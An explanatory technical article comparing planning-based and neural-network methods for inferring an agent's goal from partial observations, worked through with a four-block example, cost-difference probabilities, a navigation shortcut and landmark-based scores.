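# Symbolic plan recognition and neural networks compared for inferring an agent's goal from partial observations

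## What a goal recogniser is given and what it returns

A goal recogniser is a program that takes a record of some of an agent's actions and picks the agent's most likely goal from a list. The agent might be a cook in a kitchen, a robot in a warehouse, a player in a computer game or an intruder on a computer network. There are two main kinds of recogniser. Symbolic (or model-based) recognisers use a written description of how each action changes the world, and most use methods from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes a sequence of actions to reach a goal from a starting situation. Learned recognisers are mostly neural networks, trained on examples of past behaviour labelled with the agent's actual goal. Comparing the two fairly takes some care because they start from different information.

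*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal recognition from two tasks it is easily confused with, activity recognition and plan recognition. Activity recognition turns low-level data, such as accelerometer readings or video, into a label for what someone is doing, like running, cooking or driving. Goal recognition infers an agent's goal from a sequence of discrete actions, which an activity recogniser may have supplied. Plan recognition infers both the goal and the full ordered sequence of actions, including unobserved actions and those still to come. Older papers often use "plan recognition" for both goal and plan recognition, even when their programs return only goals.

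### A world of four blocks

*Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example with four blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. Block A starts on top of block C, and blocks B, C and D are on the table.

A fact (also called a fluent, proposition or atom) is a basic statement about this world that is either true or false, such as "A is on C". With four blocks, there are 25 possible facts: twelve of the form "x is on y", four each for "x is on the table", "x is clear" and "the hand holds x", and one for "the hand is empty". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. The initial state here contains eight facts: A is on C; B, C and D are on the table; A, B and D are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them; and the hand is empty.

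Model-based recognisers usually get their description of the actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has a domain part, which holds the kinds of fact and the actions, and a problem part, which holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. ANU's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a manual page from the Australian National University, notes that most planners want the two parts in separate files. The simplest subset of the language, STRIPS, is also the one that most goal recognition research uses. It defines an action by the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true or false (its effects). Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world*, a PDDL file on the Swedish university's site, has four actions:

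| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Up x | x is clear and on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty |
| Put-Down x | hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Stack x y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear |
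| Unstack x y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |

Filling in the block names gives 32 concrete actions. To apply one, a planner checks that its preconditions hold in the current state, then deletes the facts in the last column and adds those in the third.

The agent in the example carries out six actions: Unstack A C, Put-Down A, Pick-Up B, Stack B A, Pick-Up D, Stack D C. The recogniser chooses between two candidate goals. Goal 1, the agent's actual goal, is B on A and D on C. Goal 2 is D on A and B on C.

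The commonly used definition goes back to Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) and an earlier paper of theirs. A recognition problem is a triple ⟨P, 𝒢, O⟩. The planning domain P = ⟨F, I, A⟩ consists of all the facts F, the initial state I and the actions A. The set 𝒢 contains the candidate goals, each a set of facts from F. The sequence O = o₁, …, oₘ contains the observed actions. A plan a₁, …, aₙ satisfies the observations if it contains them in the same order. Formally, there must be an increasing function f from positions in O to positions in the plan such that a_f(j) = oⱼ for every j. The observations Unstack A C, Stack B A fit the plan above with f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 4, but they wouldn't fit it in the opposite order.

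The first three of the six actions fit both goals equally well. Both goals put a new block on C, so every plan for either goal has to lift A off C first (planning researchers call an unavoidable step like this a landmark). Each goal has two shortest plans, both six actions long, which differ in which tower the agent builds first. All four plans include Put-Down A. Pick-Up B comes third in one shortest plan for each goal, since the agent may be moving B to A or to C.

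Stack B A breaks the tie. Goal 1 now needs two more actions. Goal 2 needs four, because the agent would have to take B off A again, and its total rises from six to eight. Cost-based recognisers turn this gap between plan lengths into a likelihood. Pick-Up D fits either goal, and Stack D C fits only goal 1. So four of the six actions fit both goals, and either of the other two is enough to identify goal 1, at least for an agent that doesn't waste moves. The scores from the neural network system that Serina and colleagues built change at the same point. The first three actions contribute almost nothing to either goal, and Stack B A raises goal 1 and lowers goal 2. The rise in goal 1 is learned, but the drop in goal 2 comes from a hand-written rule that sets a fact's score to zero when it cannot be true at the same time as a fact the network has just predicted.

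### One goal, several goals or a probability for each

A recogniser can't always return a single goal, as the first three actions of the example show. Ramírez and Geffner's original 2009 method instead returned the set of every candidate goal with at least one optimal plan that satisfies the observations. In the example, that set contains both goals after three actions and only goal 1 after four.

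*A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) points out that a filter like this can fail to rule out any goals when it has too few observations, and can rule out all of them when the observations are noisy. Suppose the agent picks up D, puts it back, and carries on as before. No shortest plan for either goal contains Put-Down D, so the filter returns nothing, although anyone watching would still say goal 1.

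Later recognisers therefore tend to return a ranking, or a probability P(G | O) for each goal G given the observations O. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(O | G) × P(G), where P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that nearly all planning-based methods treat the candidate goals as equally likely instead of using an informative prior. That seems a real handicap if the agent builds the same two towers nine days out of ten. A network trained on that agent's history can learn the imbalance from the labels without anyone specifying it.

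Both kinds of recogniser normally assume that the true goal is on the list. If the agent in the example only wanted all four blocks on the table, it would stop after Put-Down A, and the recogniser would still divide its probability between goal 1 and goal 2. A goal with a high probability is more likely than the other candidates, but it may still explain the behaviour poorly. Most of this research also assumes "keyhole" recognition, in which the agent is unaware of the observer and neither helps nor misleads it.

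### Two meanings of "half the plan"

Papers report accuracy at different levels of observability, for instance with 30%, 50% or 70% of the plan visible, but the percentage has two meanings.

Partial observation usually means that actions may be missing from anywhere in the plan. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define an observation sequence as k of the plan's m actions in their original order, and the observation percentage as 100 × k/m. The recogniser typically gets the whole sequence at once, after the agent has finished. Partial observation can also mean that the recogniser gets only the beginning of the plan, without gaps. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, cut their sequences at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, arguing that this is closer to recognition in real time. The online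 setting of Serina and colleagues also uses the beginning of the plan, but the recogniser gives a new answer after every action and has no information about how long the plan will be.

The four-block plan shows how much this matters. The table gives the chance that a random selection of actions includes at least one of the two Stack actions, and whether the same number of actions from the start of the plan includes one.

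| Actions seen, out of six | Gaps anywhere: chance of a decisive action | Beginning only: decisive action seen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | no |
| 2 | 60% | no |
| 3 | 80% | no |
| 4 | 93% | yes |
| 5 | 100% | yes |

At 50% observability, a perfect recogniser would identify the goal four times out of five when the observed actions have gaps between them, and never when they form an unbroken beginning. Gaps make it harder to track the current state, though. A model-based recogniser that knows the initial state can work out exactly where every block is now from an unbroken beginning, but it generally can't when actions are missing. Accuracies "at 50%" under the two conventions therefore shouldn't be compared directly, and Chiari and colleagues raise this difference between their own tests and those of Maynard and colleagues.

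Missing observations differ from noisy ones, where the record includes actions the agent never took. Some recognisers take observations of states rather than actions. This can be more realistic with a camera, because computer vision may locate objects more reliably than it identifies what someone is doing to them.

### What someone has to supply

| | Model-based recogniser | Learned recogniser |
|---|---|---|
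| Written before use | Preconditions and effects of every action, usually in PDDL | A fixed vocabulary: an index for every possible action and for every possible goal or goal fact |
| Examples before use | None | Many action sequences labelled with the true goal |
| Computation before use | None, or landmarks and path costs worked out in advance | Training, once per list of goals or once per domain |
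| Supplied with each problem | Initial state, candidate goals, observations | Observations; candidate goals unless training fixed them; in some systems the initial state |
| Computation during use | Calls to a planner, or a cheaper estimate based on planning techniques | A pass through the network, sometimes followed by a scoring step |

The learned systems differ most in whether they use the initial state. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines the model-free problem as one in which the recogniser has the initial state but no domain model. GRNet, the network of Chiari and colleagues, uses neither and takes only the names of the observed actions. Serina and colleagues use the initial state when they combine their network's predictions.

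The fixed vocabulary strictly limits which objects the network can represent. Chiari and colleagues allow up to 22 blocks in this domain, which gives 968 actions and 506 facts, excluding facts about the hand. A 23rd block has no index, so the network cannot represent an action that moves it. A PDDL model has no such limit, because its action descriptions apply to any block in the problem file.

A learned recogniser may still need a domain model, though before training rather than during recognition. Chiari and colleagues trained on 55,000 examples per domain, which they produced by running a planner on randomly generated problems. To run the planner, someone first had to write the preconditions and effects of the actions. Training on logs of real behaviour removes this need, but someone has to collect and label the logs.

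Gusmão and colleagues prompt a large language model with the PDDL domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observations. This approach uses no planner or labelled examples, so it doesn't fit either the symbolic or the neural category in this comparison.

Labelled examples also carry information that a domain model lacks. If the agent in the training data always builds the tower on A first, its third action is always Pick-Up B under goal 1 and Pick-Up D under goal 2. A network could learn to identify the goal from that action, one action before the domain model gives any grounds for doing so. This helps if the next agent has the same habit, but otherwise the network will give a wrong answer with high confidence. Variety among plans for one goal can cause errors in a symbolic recogniser too. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*,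 Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five plans for a single blocks goal and randomly dropped half the actions from each. A landmark-based recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five.

### What the networks compute

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the network's outputs on labelled examples move closer to the labels. The three types relevant here differ mainly in how they take in a sequence or a map.

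A dense (fully connected) network needs an input of fixed length. In the four-block world, one could reserve six places, one for each action in the plan, and give each place 32 numbers, with a 1 for the action observed there and 0 for the others (one-hot encoding). Places without an observation stay at zero. Each of several successive layers then computes γ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b are weights, and γ is a simple non-linear function. Stack B A in the first place and Stack B A in the fourth are unrelated inputs with separate weights, so what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other. Maynard and colleagues worked around this by adding copies of each short training sequence, shifted along by one place at a time.

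A recurrent network processes one action at a time with the same weights at every step, and passes a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual version. Its stored vector c changes at step t according to

c_t = i_t ∗ ĉ_t + f_t ∗ c_{t−1}

where ĉ_t is new content computed from the current action and the previous output, and ∗ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The "gates" i_t and f_t contain numbers between 0 and 1 and control how much new content enters and how much old content survives. When f_t stays close to 1, the trace of an early action such as Unstack A C can still affect the answer several steps later. Sequences of different lengths are no problem in principle, and order matters by construction.

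Convolutional networks suit maps because their filters respond to a local pattern, such as a path bending round a wall, wherever it occurs. Maynard and colleagues used them to predict where an agent was heading on grids of 64 by 64 cells. The input had four layers of information, which marked the starting position, the possible destinations, the observed positions and the remaining walkable cells. A filter of 3 by 3 weights slides over the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. A second layer of filters draws on areas of 5 by 5 cells, and further layers draw on larger areas. The blocks world has no natural map-like layout, and Maynard and colleagues used a dense network for it and the other non-navigation domains.

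Whatever the type, the last layer turns raw scores into an answer, commonly with softmax or the sigmoid function. Softmax replaces each raw score z_i with e^{z_i} divided by the sum of e^{z_j} over all the outputs, so the results are positive and add up to one. With one output per candidate goal, they can serve as probabilities. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^{−z}), treats each output separately and returns a number between 0 and 1. Raw scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12 under softmax, but 0.88 and 0.50 under the sigmoid.

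Softmax suits questions with exactly one right answer, such as which of five destinations the agent is heading for, while the sigmoid suits questions where several answers can be right together, such as which facts belong to the goal. Under goal 1, for example, "B is on A" and "D is on C" should both score close to 1. GRNet scores facts with sigmoids, adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal, and picks the goal with the largest total. The totals aren't probabilities (in one worked example they come to 1.017 and 0.003), but this method allows the list of goals to change from one problem to the next. A softmax network with one output per goal has no output for a goal missing from its training list, whereas a network that scores facts can rank any new goal built from facts it already covers.

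## Scoring goals by the cost of plans

Most model-based recognisers do without training examples by assuming that the agent prefers low-cost plans. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Most benchmarks give every action a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost (or optimal) plan is the shortest. If the agent's behaviour fits a short plan for goal 1 but would be a detour on the way to goal 2, the agent is probably pursuing goal 1.

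Older recognisers compared the observations with a plan library, a hand-written collection of the plans an agent might follow. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, dropped the library and had a planner generate plans from the domain model as needed. This saves a lot of writing and copes better with goals that have several parts. In the four-block world, if the goal is only B on A, the shortest plan is to pick up B and put it on A. But A is still on C, so an agent that also wants D on C would have to undo the move. A library with a separate plan for each tower wouldn't show how to merge them, whereas a planner given both towers as one goal finds the right order.

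### Making a plan contain the observations

An ordinary planner has no input for a record of what someone has already done. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the planning problem so that containing the observed actions, in the right order, becomes part of the goal. Planning researchers call this kind of rewriting a compilation. Suppose that the recogniser has seen Unstack A C and, some time later, Stack B A. In Ramírez and Geffner's simpler 2010 version, the compilation works like this:

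1. Add two new facts, seen-1 and seen-2. Both are false at the start, and no action ever makes them false again.
2. Give Unstack A C an extra effect, which makes seen-1 true.
3. Give Stack B A an extra conditional effect, which makes seen-2 true if seen-1 is already true.
4. Ask the planner for the cheapest plan that reaches the candidate goal with seen-2 true, and then for the cheapest plan that reaches it with seen-2 false.

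The fact seen-2 can become true only if the plan contains both actions in the observed order, with any number of other actions around them. The first request in step 4 therefore covers exactly the plans that satisfy the observations, and the second covers all the others. If the agent performs the same action twice, the second occurrence gets a renamed copy of the action. The original 2009 compilation was a little larger because it added a separate copy of every observed action. Each copy's precondition was the fact that marked the previous observation.

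The same method handles other kinds of evidence. To encode an observed fact, such as "B is on A", Ramírez and Geffner add a dummy action that requires the fact and changes nothing else. An action's absence can also be evidence. If a camera would certainly have caught an action but the record doesn't contain it, they delete that action from the domain.

### The exact test of 2009

The 2009 method assumes that the agent follows only optimal plans. For each goal, it computes the cost of the lowest-cost plan, then the cost of the lowest-cost plan that also contains the observations. It keeps the goal if the two costs are equal and discards it otherwise.

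Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a tower of six lettered blocks that the agent rearranges to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The recogniser observes the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Only "tray" can be spelled with these actions at no extra cost. T is the top block in that word, so the agent has to put it on the table and pick it up again later. In "yeast" T is the bottom block and can stay on the table, and "year" doesn't use it.

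The second search for each goal takes less computation than an ordinary one because the planner can abandon any partial plan once its estimated total cost exceeds the cost found in the first search. However, the filter leaves many goals in place when little of the plan has been observed. In problems with about 20 candidate words, an average of 10.3 words remained after 10% of the plan, compared with 2.1 after 50% and 1.2 after the whole plan.

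### From cost differences to probabilities

Under the 2009 test, one wasted step rules out a goal just as firmly as twenty. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method measures the waste instead. Let c(G, O) be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that contains the observations, and c(G, ¬O) the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't. A plan belongs to the second group if it leaves out even one observed action or has them in a different order. The cost difference is

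Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

The method then assumes that probability falls exponentially with cost, a pattern known from physics as a Boltzmann distribution. P(O | G) is proportional to exp(−β c(G, O)), and the probability of not seeing O is proportional to exp(−β c(G, ¬O)), where β is a positive constant. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

P(O | G) = exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

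This is the sigmoid function that GRNet uses to score facts, applied to −βΔ. If including the observations does not change the plan's cost, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The likelihood is lower when following the observed behaviour costs more than avoiding it, and higher when it costs less. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors to give a probability for each goal.

Suppose the recogniser in the four-block example has observed only Stack B A, with equal priors and β = 1. No other action puts B on A, so every plan for goal 1 includes this action. The cost of avoiding it is therefore infinite, Δ is minus infinity, and the likelihood is 1. Goal 2 takes eight actions with Stack B A and six without, so Δ is 2 and the likelihood is exp(−2)/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.12. Since the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by their total of 1.12 gives goal 1 a probability of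 about 0.89 and goal 2 about 0.11.

The answer hardly changes if the recogniser has seen all four actions up to Stack B A. The agent could reach goal 1 without taking those four actions in that order, for example by resting B on D while it moves A, but it would need eight actions instead of six. Δ is now −2 for goal 1 and 2 for goal 2, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

The method also handles a clumsy agent that picks up D and puts it back before carrying on, a case where the 2009 filter fails. If this happens before Stack B A, the shortest plan that fits the record has eight actions for goal 1 and ten for goal 2, compared with six for either goal when the plan need not fit the record. The likelihoods drop to 0.12 for goal 1 and 0.018 for goal 2. Neither goal explains the behaviour well, but goal 1 explains it much better, so its probability is still 0.87.

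The constant β sets the strength of the assumption that the agent avoids waste. The table gives the probability of goal 1 after the four actions for several values of β. In the last column, goal 2 is taken to be nine times as likely as goal 1 before the agent starts.

| β | Goal 1, equal priors | Goal 1, prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
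| 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

With equal priors, β changes the recogniser's confidence but never the order of the goals, because a smaller Δ always means a higher likelihood. It can change which goal ranks first when the priors are unequal, as the last column shows. The right value of β also depends on the units, since measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every Δ by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Other methods have adopted the constant too. For example, *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) uses it to model how an agent chooses between ways of breaking a task into smaller ones.

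### Two debatable choices in the formula

Ramírez and Geffner calculate Δ by subtracting the cost of the best plan that avoids the observations from the cost of the best plan that matches them. Subtracting the cost of the best plan overall would be simpler, but they defend their choice with an example in which an agent starts at the bottom of a grid with three possible destinations in a row at the top. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives step counts for this example. The agent moves straight up through a cell that lies on a shortest path to all three destinations. The left and right destinations are 15 steps away whether or not the agent passes through that cell, while the middle one takes 10 steps through the cell and 12 around it. Δ is therefore −2 for the middle destination and 0 for the other two, and with β = 1 and equal priors the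 middle one gets a probability of 0.47. The simpler subtraction gives Δ = 0 for all three destinations, and so gives each a probability of one third.

Favouring the middle destination seems reasonable, since an agent going there has to pass through the observed cell, while an agent going to another destination might not. But Masters and Sardina point out that the formula applies this reasoning inconsistently. They block off part of the grid, leaving only two shortest paths to the left destination but 3,003 to the right one. Passing through the observed cell should now strongly favour the left destination, but the formula gives both a Δ of 0 because each has at least one shortest path that avoids the cell.

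Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations with the lowest-cost plan that does not. This choice is debatable, and they acknowledge that it is an approximation. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, while counting plans would give 0.25. The approximation works well when low-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and there are few ties, but problems with blocks and grids have many ties.

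Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, get round this by using a top-k planner to generate many good plans for each goal, then adding up the plans' probabilities. A plan's probability depends on its cost and on how well it fits the observations, so a plan can miss an observation and still count. This matters when the record contains mistakes, because the original compilation forces a plan to include every recorded action, even one that the agent never took. Sohrabi and colleagues found better recognition in most domains when observations were unreliable. According to Maynard and colleagues, though, the method needs about 1,000 plans to match the results of Ramírez and Geffner.

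### A shortcut for navigation

When the agent is moving around a map, Masters and Sardina show that a recogniser can rank the destinations from just two path lengths each. Their formula is

Δ = c(n, g) − c(s, g)

where s is the starting position, n is the agent's last seen position and g is a candidate destination. It measures how much closer the agent is to g now than when it started.

They reach this in two steps, first replacing the cost of avoiding the observations with the cost of the best path overall. The two costs differ only if every optimal path contains all the observations, as with the middle destination above. Otherwise they are equal, including when the observed path is already a detour.

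The second step splits the cheapest path through the observations into a stretch from s through the observed positions to n and a stretch from n to g. The first stretch is the same for every destination, so it cancels out when the recogniser compares destinations.

A small example shows what this keeps and loses. On an open grid with only horizontal and vertical moves, the agent starts in column 4, row 1. The left destination is in column 1, row 5, and the right destination is in column 7, row 5. The last observation places the agent in column 2, row 2. It may have come directly, in three steps, or it may have taken seven steps by moving two cells right, one up and four left.

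| | Left destination | Right destination | Probability of left, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from start, c(s, g) | 7 | 7 | |
| Steps from last position, c(n, g) | 4 | 8 | |
| Δ from the shortcut | −3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Δ from the full method, direct path | 0 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Δ from the full method, wandering path | 4 | 8 | 0.98 |

The gap between the two destinations is 4 in every row of Δ, so their ranking never changes, but the probabilities do because the sigmoid flattens out for negative Δ. Masters and Sardina compensate by adding a large constant to each Δ, which would bring the shortcut's probability to 0.98 here. The shortcut also can't distinguish a purposeful agent from one that has been zigzagging between destinations. The full method doesn't usefully distinguish them either. It gives the likelier destination a slightly higher probability when the agent wanders than when it travels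 directly, which seems backwards.

Because none of the costs depend on the route, a program that knows the entrances and destinations can compute all the path lengths in advance and store the goal probabilities for every position in a map. It can then infer the agent's goal by looking up one cell. The full method can't do this because it would need an entry for every possible sequence of observations.

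Masters and Sardina also calculate a radius around each destination within which that destination is certain to be the most probable. For the left destination, the radius is half of c(left, right) + c(s, left) − c(s, right), which comes to (6 + 7 − 7)/2 = 3 steps. A guard who only cares about that destination could ignore the agent until it came within three steps. Outside the radius, the destination may or may not be the most probable. In the example, the agent is four steps from the left destination, which is still the more likely one.

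Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on 774 problems, using maps from the computer game StarCraft and layouts of connected rooms. In the room layouts, the full method took about a minute or more per problem, and in several conditions the average exceeded the three-minute limit. The shortcut took about three seconds. Its probabilities usually differed from the full method's, but it always ranked the same destination first or joint first.

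The shortcut works because a position on a map fully describes the situation. In most other domains, a single observation shows much less. Masters and Sardina give the example of someone who loads a gun and then arrives at an airport, where the candidate goals are an assassination and a holiday. The arrival alone doesn't help distinguish between them. In the four-block world, Stack B A doesn't show whether D is already on C, so the recogniser can't determine how many actions remain. Even on a map, a car's fuel level can matter if the car must detour to a petrol station to reach one of the destinations.

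The first of the two steps does carry over to other domains. It gives goal 1 in the four-block example a probability of 0.81 after the first four actions, compared with 0.88 from the full formula. The two values differ because both optimal plans for goal 1 contain those actions in that order. Masters and Sardina expect this situation to be rarer in general planning than on maps, since agents can often swap two actions without raising the plan's cost. Fewer such swaps are possible with blocks, because a block can't move while another is on top of it.

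### Run time

*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) shows that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even for basic STRIPS. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with problem size, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. According to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), finding the best goals by cost difference is also PSPACE-complete, so the compilation leaves the worst-case difficulty unchanged.

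The 2010 method calls the planner twice for every candidate goal. With 20 goals, it solves 40 planning problems, and another 40 each time it updates its answer after a new action. The 2009 test needs fewer planner calls for these updates because the cost of the best plan without observations stays the same, so the planner computes it only once per goal.

One way to save time is to use a planner that settles for a reasonably good plan. Ramírez and Geffner compared an optimal planner with LAMA, which is faster but doesn't guarantee the shortest plan. In one mode, LAMA kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per recognition problem, and in the "greedy" mode it stopped at the first plan it found. The table shows the average time per problem with half of the plan visible, and how often the true goal was the recogniser's best or joint best answer. Each row covers 15 problems.

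| Domain (average number of goals) | Optimal planner | LAMA, up to 240 s | Greedy LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks (20) | 1,423 s, 100% | 242 s, 100% | 53 s, 54% |
| Intrusion detection (15) | 104 s, 100% | 195 s, 100% | 4.4 s, 100% |
| Logistics (10) | 813 s, 100% | 239 s, 100% | 5.4 s, 100% |
| Moving keys on a grid (7.5) | 203 s, 100% | 72 s, 100% | 9.2 s, 100% |
| Kitchen (3) | 219 s, 100% | 81 s, 100% | 0.7 s, 100% |

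In four of the five domains, greedy LAMA was more than 20 times as fast and lost no accuracy. In the word domain, it missed the true goal almost half the time, and every time when only 10% of the plan was visible. Ramírez and Geffner's description of greedy LAMA as "not lagging far behind in quality" is too generous for that domain.

The formula depends on the difference between two costs, so a small error in either can matter. Suppose a fast but inexact planner searches for a plan that reaches goal 2 without Stack B A, and finds one with eight actions instead of six. Δ drops from 2 to 0, and the probability of goal 2 rises from 0.11 to 0.33. Such errors matter more when the candidate goals are 20 similar words than when they are breakfast, lunch and dinner.

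Ramírez and Geffner had already tried a faster method in 2009. For each goal, they computed a single "relaxed" plan, which ignores everything that actions make false, and counted how many observations it could include. In the word domain with half of the plan visible, this took 0.35 seconds, compared with 1,288 seconds for the exact test. The number of goals that survived both tests was 84% of the number that survived at least one. For navigation it was 100%.

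Computation time is a more serious problem for robots. A motion planner has to find a path that avoids collisions and respects the way the robot moves, and *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) notes that planning for a single observation and a single candidate goal can take many minutes. The paper proposes a method that doesn't call a planner during recognition.

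Maynard and colleagues timed both cost-based methods and their own networks. The networks were more accurate in most tests. On small navigation maps, the full cost-based method took about one second per prediction, while Masters and Sardina's shortcut took 10 microseconds after seven seconds of preparation. A dense network was about as fast as the shortcut after ten seconds of training, so it has no real speed advantage on a fixed map. In the other domains, which have no equivalent table of costs, the full method took minutes and sometimes hours, while the network took about a millisecond. These longer times come from an optimal planner, and the greedy times above suggest that a suboptimal one would need less than the several minutes Maynard and colleagues assumed.

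People still use the method, even though it takes a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) computes two optimal plan costs for every goal. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition*, by Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2024), combines a neural network with the exact 2009 test, which is slow but reliable, and calls the planner only when the network's answer is judged unreliable.

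### Wrong models and wasteful agents

Goal recognition can fail even with a perfect planner if the domain model is wrong. Suppose the four-block model omits the fact that Unstack makes the lower block clear. Nothing can ever go on C, so the planner finds no plan for either goal, and the recogniser has no costs to compare. Wrong costs are harder to notice than this kind of error, because the recogniser still returns a confident answer. If the grid in the navigation example had a patch of mud that the model left out, an agent bound for the right destination might sensibly go around it to the left, and under the formula every step would be evidence for the wrong destination. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) treats recognition with a flawed model as a separate research problem.

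Even when the observer's model is correct, an agent that wastes moves or deliberately misleads the observer causes the same trouble. The standard remedy is to lower β, but with equal priors this only makes the observer less confident in the wrong answer. If the agent in column 2 is really heading right, the shortcut still favours the left destination, with a probability of 0.78 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.1. A low β also weakens the evidence from agents that behave sensibly. In tests, Masters and Sardina found that β = 1 tended to push probabilities to 0 or 1, while β = 0.01 made the destinations almost equally likely. They settled on 0.1, for maps where the optimal paths had an average cost between 233 and 372.

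A fixed β must be chosen in advance to suit every agent. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) instead estimate how far the agent has strayed from optimal behaviour and flatten the probabilities accordingly. This would correct the full method's odd result of favouring the wandering agent in the grid example, but it still doesn't reveal where a wasteful agent is going.

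## Faster scores from landmarks and linear programs

Ramírez and Geffner's method is slow mainly because a planner has to find complete plans, although the recogniser uses only their costs. Two later methods skip this search. One counts how many of each goal's unavoidable steps the agent has completed, and the other estimates plan costs by solving a set of linear inequalities.

### Finding the landmarks

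Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, score goals by their landmarks. A landmark here is a fact, or a group of facts, that must hold at some point in every plan for the goal. An existing algorithm from planning research finds landmarks by working backwards:

1. Take a fact in the goal, such as "B is on A". Only Stack B A makes it true, so the preconditions of that action (the hand holds B, and A is clear) must hold together at some point. They become a candidate landmark.
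2. Do the same for those preconditions, and continue back to the initial state. If several actions can make a fact true, keep only the preconditions they share.
3. Check each candidate by removing every action that achieves it. If the goal is now out of reach, the candidate is a landmark.

Step 3 uses a relaxed version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. This makes the check fast, and the check never accepts a false landmark, because a goal that can't be reached in the relaxed problem can't be reached in the real one either. The algorithm misses some landmarks. For example, the hand holds A at some point in every plan for goal 1, but working back through preconditions doesn't reveal this. Finding every landmark is PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as planning.

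For goal 1 of the four-block example (B on A and D on C), the algorithm gives seven landmarks:

| Landmark | Leads to | True at the start? | Goals that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is clear and on the table; hand is empty | B on A | yes | both |
| Hand holds B; A is clear | B on A | no | goal 1 |
| B is on A | B on A | no | goal 1 |
| D is clear and on the table; hand is empty | D on C | yes | both |
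| A is on C and clear; hand is empty | D on C | yes | both |
| Hand holds D; C is clear | D on C | no | goal 1 |
| D is on C | D on C | no | goal 1 |

Swapping B and D gives the list for goal 2.

### Two ways to score a goal

The recogniser marks a landmark as achieved if all of the landmark's facts are among an observed action's preconditions or the facts that action makes true. Landmarks that hold in the initial state also count as achieved. When the recogniser marks a landmark, it also marks any that must come earlier, which compensates for some missing observations. If an agent has to pass through locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn, seeing it arrive at 3 is enough to mark all three.

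Each fact in a goal has its own landmarks, and the completion score is the average of the share achieved for each fact. At the start, goal 1 has one of three landmarks for "B is on A" and two of four for "D is on C", so its score is (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42. After Stack B A, it is (3/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), a comparison of landmark-finding algorithms, defines the score more simply as the number of achieved landmarks divided by the total, which gives 3/7 at the start and 5/7 after Stack B A.

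The uniqueness score gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. A landmark's weight is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that have it. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks. In the example, the three shared landmarks weigh 0.5 each and the other four weigh 1 each, for a total of 5.5. Goal 1 starts at 1.5/5.5, or 0.27, and rises to 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, after Stack B A.

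| Last action seen | Completion: goal 1 | Completion: goal 2 | Uniqueness: goal 1 | Uniqueness: goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pick-Up B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Stack B A | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Pick-Up D | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Stack D C | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

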